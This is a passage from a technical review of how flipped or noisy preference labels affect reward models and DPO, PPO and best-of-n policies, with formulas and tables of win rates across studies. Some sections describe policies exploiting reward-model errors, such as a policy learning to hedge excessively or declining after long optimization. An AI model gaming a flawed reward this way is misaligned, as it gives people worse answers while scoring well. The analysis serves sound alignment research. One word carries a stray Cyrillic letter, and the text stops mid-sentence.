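That extra movement is puzzling, because shrunken margins act like a higher β and should make the policy move less. In the example with three responses at β = 0.1, shrinking every score to 40% of its size would lower C's probability from 83% to 19%.

One likely reason is rescaling. Zhang and colleagues describe using PPO-max, a version of PPO that normalizes reward scores. If they also used it for these runs, it would have stretched the noisy model's scores back to the usual range without correcting any wrong rankings. Those rankings would then have affected the policy as strongly as if the scores had never shrunk.

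KL divergence also depends on which responses are overrated, because it is larger when a policy moves to responses that the reference model rarely gives. With correct scores and β = 0.1, the example policy gives A almost every time, at a KL divergence of 1.2. With C overrated, the divergence is 3.6, since C started at 1% and A at 30%. Noise would therefore move the policy further from the reference model if it led the reward model to overrate unusual responses. The results in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* agree with this. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically moved less far from their starting point before reaching a given gold score.

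Chance could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues report one win rate for each reward model and no spread between repeated runs. In the robot experiments, noise raised the divergence in three of four comparisons but lowered it in the fourth, from 7.4 to 6.7. Repeating the PPO runs without rescaling the scores would be a simple test of the first explanation. If rescaling was responsible, the noise-trained policy should then move less than the clean-trained one.

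### Does the loss grow with optimization?

Every policy starts training identical to the SFT model, so the choice of reward model makes no difference at first. Under both views, a gap in win rate will then open between the policies trained on clean and noisy labels, but the views differ on what happens next. If the noisy reward keeps the same correlation with quality throughout training, as in the normal model, the gap peaks and then narrows, because both policies keep improving until they win nearly every comparison. If errors compound, the gap keeps widening and the policy trained on noisy labels eventually gets worse.

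Zhang and colleagues observed a late fall in gold score, which supports compounding, as does the difference that 25% noise made to best-of-n in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. Wu found smaller best-of-n gains at higher swap rates, but tested only up to 64 responses, a KL divergence of about 3.2, while Coste and colleagues went to 8.4. Wu's test would not have shown a decline that appears only under stronger optimization.

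None of these experiments compares the win rates of policies trained with clean and noisy labels at several matched levels of KL divergence, which would settle the matter more directly. Coste and colleagues came closest. They reported gold scores for both kinds of label across the whole KL range, but they measured win rates only at the end of training, and only between ensembles and single reward models.

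If the loss grows with optimization, a developer who cannot afford better labels should be able to recover much of it by stopping earlier or raising β. Raising β stopped the decline in the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, but also lowered quality. In the 2024 Google experiment, which used DPO, a higher β generally did not protect against wrong labels. Compounding may therefore be mainly a problem for methods that sample new responses and search among them for high scores.

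## The view that noise erases the finest distinctions first

A reward model that can't tell an excellent response from a good one may still do well on a test set, because many test pairs contrast a good response with a clearly worse one. But as the policy improves, most of its responses are good, and the reward model can only improve it further by ranking those correctly. On this view, flipped labels erase small distinctions in quality before large ones, so the reward model stays accurate on the test set but gets worse at improving a policy that is already good.

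The view is compatible with the idea that errors compound, but it is more specific about where the harmful errors lie. It depends on the claims that errors among the best responses do the most damage and that flipped labels cause errors there first. The first claim has much better support.

### Why errors among the best responses cost most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how the damage depends on where a reward model makes errors. They suppose a function f turns each response's true reward r\* into its learned reward, r = f(r\*). A response's true reward is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, so true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also assume learned rewards are spread evenly over the same range, so f can put responses in the wrong order but can't bunch their scores together.

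The optimal policy's win rate against the reference policy is then

win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here u is a learned reward, f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response that received it, and β is the price of moving away from the reference policy. The formula is a weighted average of true rewards, with weights that grow exponentially with the learned reward. It also gives the expected true reward, because a response's true reward is its chance of beating a random response from the reference policy. The KL divergence is

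KL = e^(1/β) / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)] − 1 − log[β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

The function f does not appear in the second formula, so reward errors of this kind change how good the policy becomes but not how far it moves.

At β = 0.1, the top tenth of learned rewards carries 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. At β = 1, the shares are 15% and 6%. (These values of β apply to rewards between 0 and 1, so they are not comparable with the settings in other experiments.)

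*Chasing the Tail* plots what happens when a reward model reverses the order of the best or the worst responses and ranks the rest correctly. Evaluating the formula for a few cases gives these win rates:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | β = 1 (KL 0.04) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 58.2% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 58.2% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
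| Top half reversed | 75% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Bottom half reversed | 75% | 56.6% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Bottom nine-tenths reversed | 19% | 46.9% | 64.2% | 97.4% |

Two reward models with 75% accuracy produce policies that win 52% and 98% of the time under strong optimization. Another reward model ranks only 19% of pairs correctly, yet its policy ends up nearly as good as one trained on perfect rewards, because it ranks the top tenth of responses correctly. Shang and colleagues similarly found that errors on responses below the policy's average do little harm.

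The table also shows that the loss is limited, which people who make this argument tend to leave out. Reversing the top tenth lowers the win rate by 6 points at β = 0.02 and can never lower it by more than 10, because at worst the policy settles on responses that beat 90% of the reference policy's. The win rate against the SFT model collapses only if the reward model gets much more than the finest distinctions wrong.

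Applying this to label noise is an inference, because *Chasing the Tail* studies misspecified rewards and does not flip any labels. Its function f gives the same score to every response of the same quality, whereas random flips would raise some of those scores and lower others.

### Rubrics that separate great from good

The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* replace the usual reward model with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share that a response meets. GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each prompt and revised it after comparing pairs of responses. The pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a diverse set of 16 leading models.

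One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. GPT-4.1 then added criteria, including one for recommending an urgent scan, which only one response had done. The new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

The experimenters used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 compared the results with responses from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. To measure accuracy, the experimenters checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B and on pairs from the weaker base model:

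| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger model's pairs | Accuracy, weaker model's pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
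| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence here that accuracy on the stronger responses matters most. Replacing a good pair with a great one raised accuracy on the stronger responses by 3.6 points and lowered it on the weaker ones by 1.2, and the policy improved in all three domains. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the cruder rubrics also peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

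The last two rows suggest the opposite. Diverse pairs lowered accuracy on the stronger responses and raised it on the weaker ones, and win rates rose again. With 1,000 prompts, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither comparison is conclusive.

The experimenters counted a tie as an error, and a coarse rubric often gives two strong responses the same score, so accuracies below 50% do not mean that the rubrics tended to score the worse response higher. A reward model trained on flipped labels rarely produces ties, but it sometimes ranks responses in the wrong order.

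An appendix reports results for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the health prompts, and they don't fit well with a simple version of the view. A reward model trained on comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro's excellent responses produced a policy with a 22.4% win rate, compared with 26.8% for one trained on the base model's own, weaker responses. Learning from comparisons between excellent responses did not help by itself, apparently because the reward model picked up superficial features of Gemini's writing.

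### Can random flips erase a fine distinction?

Noise in preference labels can erase the finest distinctions first only if the data are limited or the errors fall mostly on close pairs. With unlimited data, random label flips shrink large reward margins proportionally more than small ones.

The effect of limited data is easy to work out. Suppose several annotators compare the same two responses, and a majority vote should pick the preferred one at least 95% of the time:

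| Annotators who prefer A | Labels needed, no flips | Labels needed, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 270 | about 420 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 |

Flipping a tenth of the labels multiplies both requirements by roughly 1.6. Almost any dataset has 5 labels' worth of evidence on a common question, but few have 420. With 51 labels, a majority vote finds the 90% preference almost every time, with or without flips. It finds the 55% preference 76% of the time without flips and 72% with them.

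Random flips do affect fine distinctions first, but those distinctions were already unreliable, and modest flip rates make them only slightly worse, however many labels there are. On a close pair, a 10% flip rate lowers the chance of a correct majority by at most about 5 points. The loss is small because with few labels there is little reliability to lose, and with many labels the majority is usually still correct. The largest possible loss is about 12 points at a 20% flip rate and 32 points at 40%. These limits are only a guide, because a reward model pools evidence from different prompts instead of counting votes, but they suggest that modest random flips make fine distinctions less reliable without erasing them.

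Noise may still affect the best responses more than average ones because the best are rare. If both responses in each pair come from the SFT model, only 1% of pairs contain two responses from its top tenth. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would have about 1,000 such pairs, spread over many kinds of prompt. With 10% of their labels flipped, they would be only as informative as 640 correctly labeled pairs.

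Im and Li tested both uniform flips and errors concentrated on ambiguous cases, where a wrong label becomes more likely as the evidence for the right answer weakens. Their guarantee for ranking accuracy also holds for the second kind of error at a matched noise rate, with a correction that is negligible for models as large as Llama. With both kinds, DPO's accuracy held up longer on the behaviour that the model represented more distinctly, which supports the idea that noise erases hard-to-distinguish preferences first.

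### Weak preferences in human data

In January 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues examined close pairs in HH in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair, calling the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the labelled loser higher.

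They sorted held-out pairs by preference strength and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength. Judged by GPT-4's labels, the human labels were therefore close to chance on the closest pairs and mostly wrong on the most negative ones.

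Wang, Zheng and colleagues then split the training set into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The weakest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. The next two produced models with roughly 50% accuracy, and the rest produced models that performed well. Flipping the labels in the weakest two tenths made them useful, so those pairs held information that wrong labels had reversed.

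Limited data could explain why the near-zero pairs failed. If 54.4% agreement means that 45.6% of the labels are wrong, each label carries about 1/130 as much information as a clean one. A tenth of the data, about 15,000 pairs, would then carry as much information as about 120 clean pairs. However, the reward models that sorted the pairs had trained on the same labels, so the near-zero group contains the pairs those models could not separate, whether or not the two responses were close in quality. *RLTHF* describes the same problem, in which sorting by a reward model mixes mislabeled pairs with pairs that are hard to judge. Wu's finding that swapping the least clear labels did the most damage is also hard to reconcile with the idea that close pairs carry almost no information.

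HH also casts doubt on the идea that accuracy survives because most test pairs are easy. According to Wang, Zheng and colleagues, most HH pairs show only a weak preference because both responses came from similar models. When they compared reward models trained in different ways, the accuracy differences came mainly from ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs in the validation set. Accuracy on HH therefore responds to changes on close pairs, but the labels there are too unreliable to show whether a change is an improvement.

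The label errors also affected the policy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training when the reward model had learned from the original labels, but steadily when Wang, Zheng and colleagues had flipped or softened the suspect ones. GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with the corrected labels on prompts that invited harmful answers, and the gain was smaller on ordinary requests. These corrections mostly targeted wrong labels, though, so they don't isolate the effect of losing fine distinctions.

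A more direct test is in an appendix to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, which breaks the loss of reward accuracy down by type of pair. Replacing a quarter of the HelpSteer2 labels with random draws from its seven-point scale reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing half reverses about 21%. Accuracy on RewardBench changed as follows:

| Labels replaced | Chat | Safety | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
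|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 61.9% |

The two categories where the model started out weakest lost 5 and 8 points at the lower noise level, while the other two lost about 1, as expected if noise erases the finest distinctions first. But the scores vary a lot for other reasons. In another run, the experimenters shifted every label one step up or down the scale, which changes the recorded strength of a preference without reversing it, and accuracy on Reasoning rose to 88.1%.

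Results on RM-Bench, which grades its pairs by difficulty, are mixed. Replacing a quarter of the labels changed accuracy by about a point or less at every level. Replacing half lowered accuracy by 7 points on hard pairs and 3 on normal ones, and raised it by 2 on easy ones. The hard pairs are a poor test because the model got only 42% of them right with no added noise, so something was already biasing it towards the wrong response.

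### Close in quality and high in quality

People who make this argument often treat pairs of responses that are close in quality as if they were pairs of excellent responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues print an ambiguous HH pair in which the two responses to a request for a running routine are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" They are close in quality, but neither is excellent. Conversely, if only one response in ten solves a hard problem, the best response is much better than the rest and easy to recognize.

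Flipped labels reduce reliability most on pairs of responses that are close in quality, whether both are good or bad. The exponential weights in *Chasing the Tail* apply to high-scoring responses, however far apart they are. The view therefore holds only if the close pairs are also the high-scoring ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs of one highly ranked and one middling response best predicted PPO's results, and those pairs are high in quality but not especially close.

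Labels for excellent responses could also be less accurate than average. Pan and colleagues write that tired annotators often score complex responses inconsistently, and that AI judges sometimes favour long answers with factual errors. If the best responses to a prompt tend to be long and complex, they would be mislabelled more often than others, and flipping labels at a uniform rate would understate the harm. This remains a guess, because Pan and colleagues don't measure how label errors vary with quality.

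Recent benchmarks suggest that reward models often fail to identify the best response, but they do not show that noise is the cause. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on varied preferences, a leading model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, while the best result for picking the top response out of four was 49%. Most of this gap could arise because picking the top response requires three correct comparisons instead of one. If a reward model ranks the best response above each of three rivals 70% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it ranks that response above all three only 34% of the time.

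*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes five cases in which reward models failed to recognize high quality in literary writing, complex reasoning and specialist material. The cases come from a search for pairs on which reward models disagree, so they can't show how common the failure is.

Reward models may also fail on better responses because they are unfamiliar. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model trained on the SFT model's responses becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them, even with unlimited data. Its method retrains the reward model on the same labels several times during training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. With this method, the policy kept improving after ordinary PPO had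 stalled. Since the method used no new labels, the original ones must have contained information about the better responses that the first reward model had not used.

### Distinctions that are not worth keeping

Some of the fine distinctions in a reward model are already noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork V1, a public reward model, on a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. The model gave −1.3 to the men's singles champion and −19.3 to one of the men's doubles champions, a lower score than it gave a player who had won nothing.

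On a benchmark of such questions, four public reward models scored good responses clearly above bad ones 93% to 99% of the time, but gave responses of equal merit nearly equal scores only 35% to 45% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues then grouped similar scores, gave every response in a group the same reward, and used these merged rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions and mathematics. The merged rewards produced a better policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never produced a clearly worse one.

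This suggests that a policy can do without many fine distinctions. The evidence is limited because each setting had three runs, some of which collapsed. In one comparison, average accuracy on a mathematics test was 51.6% with the original rewards and 33.4% with merged ones, but the spread was too wide for the difference to count as a clear loss. The tests also had checkable answers, so many responses were equally right. Fine distinctions may matter more in essays or advice.

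Merging scores also differs from training on noisy labels. Merging gives two responses the same reward, so the policy isn't trained to favour either, whereas noisy labels can create an arbitrary difference in reward that trains it to prefer one. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs that mostly rewarded following instructions, with the rest rewarding hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy learned to hedge excessively and became worse at following instructions, and merging similar scores limited the damage. A flipped label may therefore do less harm when it hides a real difference than when it creates a false one that the policy can exploit.

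### Larger losses against stronger opponents

If noise mainly scrambles the ranking of the best responses, a policy's win rate should fall a little against the SFT model and a lot against a strong opponent. At β = 0.02, the policy trained on the reward model that reverses the top tenth beats the SFT model 92% of the time, 6 points less than a policy trained on correct rewards. The same formula for the policies' responses implies that it would beat the correctly trained policy only 3% of the time.

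A larger loss against a stronger opponent isn't enough to confirm the view, since almost any damage looks worse against a better one. The size of the loss is more informative. A policy that had a perfect reward model but learned less, and so also beat the SFT model 92% of the time, would still beat the fully trained policy about 20% of the time, because some of its responses would be among the very best. The policy with the confused reward model almost never produces such responses.

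These figures come from an extreme case and assume a judge who ranks every pair of responses correctly. A judge who can't tell excellent responses apart would move both policies' win rates closer to 50%, and the difference between them could disappear. With a capable judge, head-to-head comparisons against a DPO policy trained on clean labels test this view much better than win rates against the SFT model.

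## How much win rate is lost at modest flip rates

In the experiments compared here, reversing a random 20% of preference labels lowered DPO policies' win rates by 1.5 to 12.5 points, or 0.8 to 6.3 points for every 10 points of flips. The loss in points was always smaller than the flip rate, so these runs show no amplification in that sense. An experiment by Xu and colleagues did show amplification, but they chose which labels to reverse by a rule instead of at random. Their first 10 points of flips lowered one DPO policy's win rate by 53 points.

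Whether flipped labels reduce win rate more than they reduce reward accuracy is a separate question. The best evidence comes from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026), which proposes a way to correct wrong labels. As a baseline, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained ordinary DPO policies at four flip rates and measured the reward accuracy and win rate of each.

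### The results side by side

The table covers only standard training methods. The two loss columns show each fall in win rate divided by the rise in flip rate, and a minus sign marks a gain.

| Study | Method, model, data | Opponent; judge | Flip rates (%) | Win rates (%) | Points lost per 10 points of flips, up to 20% | The same, beyond 20% | Reward accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
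| Gao and colleagues | DPO, T5-Large, TL;DR and Anthropic-Helpful | SFT model; gold reward model | 5 to 50 | Plotted only | Under 10 | Under 10 to 30%; 20–30 above 40% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | Not reported |
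| Wang and colleagues | DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-20, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-20, Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 | Not reported |
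| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-20, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-20, Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | GRPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | SFT model; GPT-5 | 0, 20, 40 | 55.0, 54.0, 48.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | Not reported |
| Luo and colleagues | DPO, one pass, Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | DPO, two passes on clean labels; Skywork reward model | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 37.8, 33.6, 30.1, 26.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 64.7, 65.5, 65.7, 65.9 |
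| Luo and colleagues | DPO, two passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | DPO, two passes on clean labels; Skywork reward model | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 50.0, 45.9, 41.7, 34.5 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 66.7, 65.5, 64.8, 65.3 |
| *On Symmetric Losses* | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HH | Dataset responses; GPT-4o-mini | 0, 20, 40 | 84.5, 81.8, 79.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Not compared |
| *On Symmetric Losses* | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Dataset responses; GPT-4o-mini | 0, 20, 40 | 60.3, 58.3, 55.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Not compared |
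| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, Anthropic-Helpful | SFT target responses; GPT-4 | 0, 20, 40 | 86.0, 83.5, 78.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 68.1, 66.5, 60.0 (separate reward model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, Anthropic-Harmless | SFT target responses; GPT-4 | 0, 20, 40 | 71.0, 69.5, 76.0 | 0.8 | −3.3 | As above |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, TL;DR | SFT target responses; GPT-4 | 0, 20, 40 | 68.5, 56.0, 46.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 | Not reported |
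| Zhang and colleagues | PPO, Anthropic-Helpful | Not stated | 0, 30 | 74.3, 48.7 | 8.5 over the whole range | Not separable | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | DPO, Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, flips by rule | SFT model; DeepSeek-V3 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 67.0, 60.1, 56.4, 64.7, 64.4 | 5.3 | −4.0 | 68.2, 61.8, 58.6, 55.4, 51.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | DPO, Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, flips by rule | SFT model; DeepSeek-V3 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 87.0, 34.1, 30.0, 21.1, 26.9 | 28.5 | 1.6 | 98.9, 93.5, 83.5, 73.3, 58.6 |
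| Xu and colleagues | DPO, Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, flips by rule | SFT model; GPT-4o | 20, 40 | 62.9, 56.1 | Not tested | 3.4 | 73.9, 65.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | DPO, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, flips by rule | SFT model; GPT-4o | 20, 40 | 45.8, 35.4 | Not tested | 5.2 | 71.4, 62.1 |

### Two small models judged by GPT-5

Wang and colleagues trained every reward model and policy for three passes over the data and tested them on 1,000 prompts. In all nine of their comparisons, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% lowered win rates more than raising it from 0% to 20%. DPO lost 5.0 to 8.5 points between 0% and 20%, and another 8.5 to 10.9 between 20% and 40%. The averaging argument predicts this growing loss, but *On Symmetric Losses* did not find it.

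The smallest best-of-20 loss, 1.7 points with Llama on HH, is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 prompts. The paper gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two between its rows mean little.

With 40% of the HH labels reversed, the Qwen reward model's picks won only 43.9% of the time against the SFT model's "default output". A scorer with no information should win 50% of the time against another random draw from the same model, and the shortfall is about four standard errors. Either the reward model had learned to score worse responses higher, or the default output was better than a random draw. The default output may have come from a more cautious sampling setting than the 20 candidates, and if so, 50% is the wrong baseline for a useless reward model.

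The experiment also bears on compounding errors, because Wang and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to train policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The GRPO policy lost 1.0 point at a 20% flip rate and 6.5 at 40%, much less than best-of-20 lost with the same kind of reward model. But even with no flips, it beat the SFT model only 55.0% of the time. It therefore had little win rate to lose, and it had probably not moved far enough from the SFT model to exploit errors in the reward.

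### A policy trained on clean labels as the opponent

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed. A public reward model scored the responses to 2,000 prompts, with ties counting as half a win. The opponent was a model trained with DPO for two passes on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no damage from the flips.

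After two passes, the policies' win rates, averaged over three training runs, were 45.9% at a 10% flip rate, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. Runs on the unflipped labels varied by about a point, so the 4-point loss at 10% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The one-pass policies faced the same opponent, so their win rates can be compared with those of the two-pass policies. A policy trained for two passes on labels with 20% flipped had a higher win rate than one trained for one pass on unflipped labels, 41.7% against 37.8%. With 30% flipped, the two-pass policy had a lower win rate than the one-pass policy trained on unflipped labels.

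### Putting the DPO results on one scale

Most of these win rates use different opponents, which changes the number of points lost. The prompts also affect the win rate. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), whose training recipe Luo and colleagues reused, compared the SFT model with a policy after one pass of DPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same DPO policy beat the same SFT model in 78.4% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, 67.3% on HH and 95.0% on Vicuna, a small set of test questions.

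If odds carry over between opponents, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the one-pass policy that Luo and colleagues trained with 30% of labels flipped would win 37% of the time against its clean-trained counterpart, 13 points below even. Against the SFT model, the same difference in quality would lower the win rate from 78% to 68% on UltraFeedback prompts and from 95% to 92% on Vicuna.

The same conversion estimates how often the noise-trained policy would beat the clean-trained one in each DPO experiment with random flips. Luo and colleagues measured the two-pass figure directly.

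| DPO experiment | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama, HH | 41% | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama, TL;DR | 41% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen, HH | 41% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen, TL;DR | 40% | 30% |
| Luo and colleagues, one pass | 41% | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues, two passes | 42% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic-Helpful | 45% | 37% |
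| Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic-Harmless | 48% | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TL;DR | 37% | 29% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, HH | 45% | 42% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, UltraFeedback | 48% | 45% |

The first six figures for 20% flips are nearly the same, although they come from two research groups, three datasets and two kinds of judge. Some of this agreement is luck, since sampling error alone could move each of Wang and colleagues' figures by 3 points. Zhang and colleagues judged only 300 prompts per comparison, so their figures are uncertain by 4 to 6 points, and all three at 20% flips are compatible with 41%. *On Symmetric Losses* is therefore the only study with clearly smaller win-rate losses at 20% flips.

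### Why one study found much smaller losses

The closest comparison is on HH, where Wang and colleagues and *On Symmetric Losses* both used DPO at β = 0.1 on a version of Llama-3.2-3B. The win rates without flips were almost the same, 85.4% and 84.5%. At a 40% flip rate, one win rate fell by 15.6 points and the other by 4.9.

A compressed scale can't explain this, because the same fall in odds from the same starting point lowers the win rate by the same number of points. Random errors by the judge would shrink every measured loss, and GPT-4o-mini may well make more of them than GPT-5, but they can't explain it either. A judge that picks the wrong winner in a share e of comparisons can't report a win rate above 1 − e. The reported win rate was 84.5%, so e was at most 15.5% and the true loss was at most 7.1 points.

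The number of passes might explain the threefold difference, since Wang and colleagues made three and *On Symmetric Losses* made one. Of the studies here, only Luo and colleagues' varied it. After conversion, one pass and two passes did equally well at 10% and 20% flips. At 30%, the second pass lowered the estimate from 37% to 34.5%. More passes seem to hurt at high flip rates, which is consistent with the memorization argument, but the effect is too small to explain the difference unless the third pass hurts far more than the second.

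The starting model is therefore the most likely explanation, though no study has tested it. *On Symmetric Losses* began with an instruction-tuned model that could probably already beat many of the dataset's responses. Wang and colleagues began with a base model, fine-tuned it on preferred responses, and used that same SFT model as the opponent, so every point above 50% had to come from preference training.

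Model size has no clear effect. With DPO, the 3-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models in the GPT-5 experiment did equally well after conversion. With best-of-20 at a 20% flip rate, the larger model lost less on both datasets. But the two models come from different families, and families can differ a lot at similar sizes. At a 20% flip rate, Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat its SFT model 62.9% of the time, while their 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy did so 45.8% of the time. Neither has a run without flips for comparison, so the flips may not have caused Mistral's poor result.

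The runs that converge on about 41% used β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that β matters little for DPO at a 20% flip rate. However, learning rates and datasets also differed across these runs, and none of the experiments varied β alone.

The amount of natural noise is also a guess. Flipping labels at rate η shrinks the better response's lead to 1 − 2η of its former size, whatever errors the data already contain, which may be why datasets of different quality give such similar figures. The losses look larger when measured per added wrong label. If a quarter of the HH labels were wrong at the start, each 20-point step in the flip rate added only 10 points of wrong labels. DPO with Llama would then have lost half a point of win rate per added point of error in the first step and just over one point in the second, so the second step would show slight amplification.

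Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. They flipped labels more often when a reward model scored the two responses similarly. Qwen's DPO win rates on HH were 68.7% and 56.4% at average flip rates of 20% and 40%, compared with 68.2% and 58.2% with uniform flips. The best-of-20 results also changed by no more than about 2 points, which agrees with the 2024 Google finding that the amount of noise matters more than its type.

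The GPT-5 judge was checked against human preferences at only one flip rate. Three people compared responses to 100 HH prompts from the SFT model and from the Qwen policy trained with 40% flips. They preferred the Qwen policy 62.6% of the time, and GPT-5 preferred it 62.0% of the time on the same prompts. This supports GPT-5's win rate for that policy, but it doesn't show that people would see the same gap as GPT-5 between that policy and one trained on clean labels.

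### Flips that follow a rule

To make errors depend on the content of each pair, Xu and colleagues built a small flipping model that computes a probability of error from features such as the lengths of the two responses. They adjusted the model so that this probability exceeded 80% for the intended share of pairs, then reversed every label in that share. For these pairs, 1 − 2η is therefore −1, which consistently trains the policy to prefer the worse response when a pair has certain features.

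The 53-point fall occurred on HH_Golden, a variant of HH whose preferred and rejected responses come from distinct distributions. When 10% of the labels were flipped, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 98.9% to 93.5%, while its win rate against the SFT model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. The win rate therefore fell 5.3 points per point of flip rate and 9.8 points per point of accuracy lost. This is by far the strongest case for amplification at a modest flip rate. A single failed training run probably doesn't explain it, because the win rate of SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, also fell on the same data, from 65.1% to 30.0%.

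It is less clear whether the rule did the damage or the dataset did. If a policy had learned the rule perfectly and reversed its ranking on the selected kind of pair, its accuracy would have been about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% at the four flip rates. The measured values were 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%, which fits fairly well. But Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), flipped labels at random on a smaller version of the same dataset and obtained much the same accuracies:

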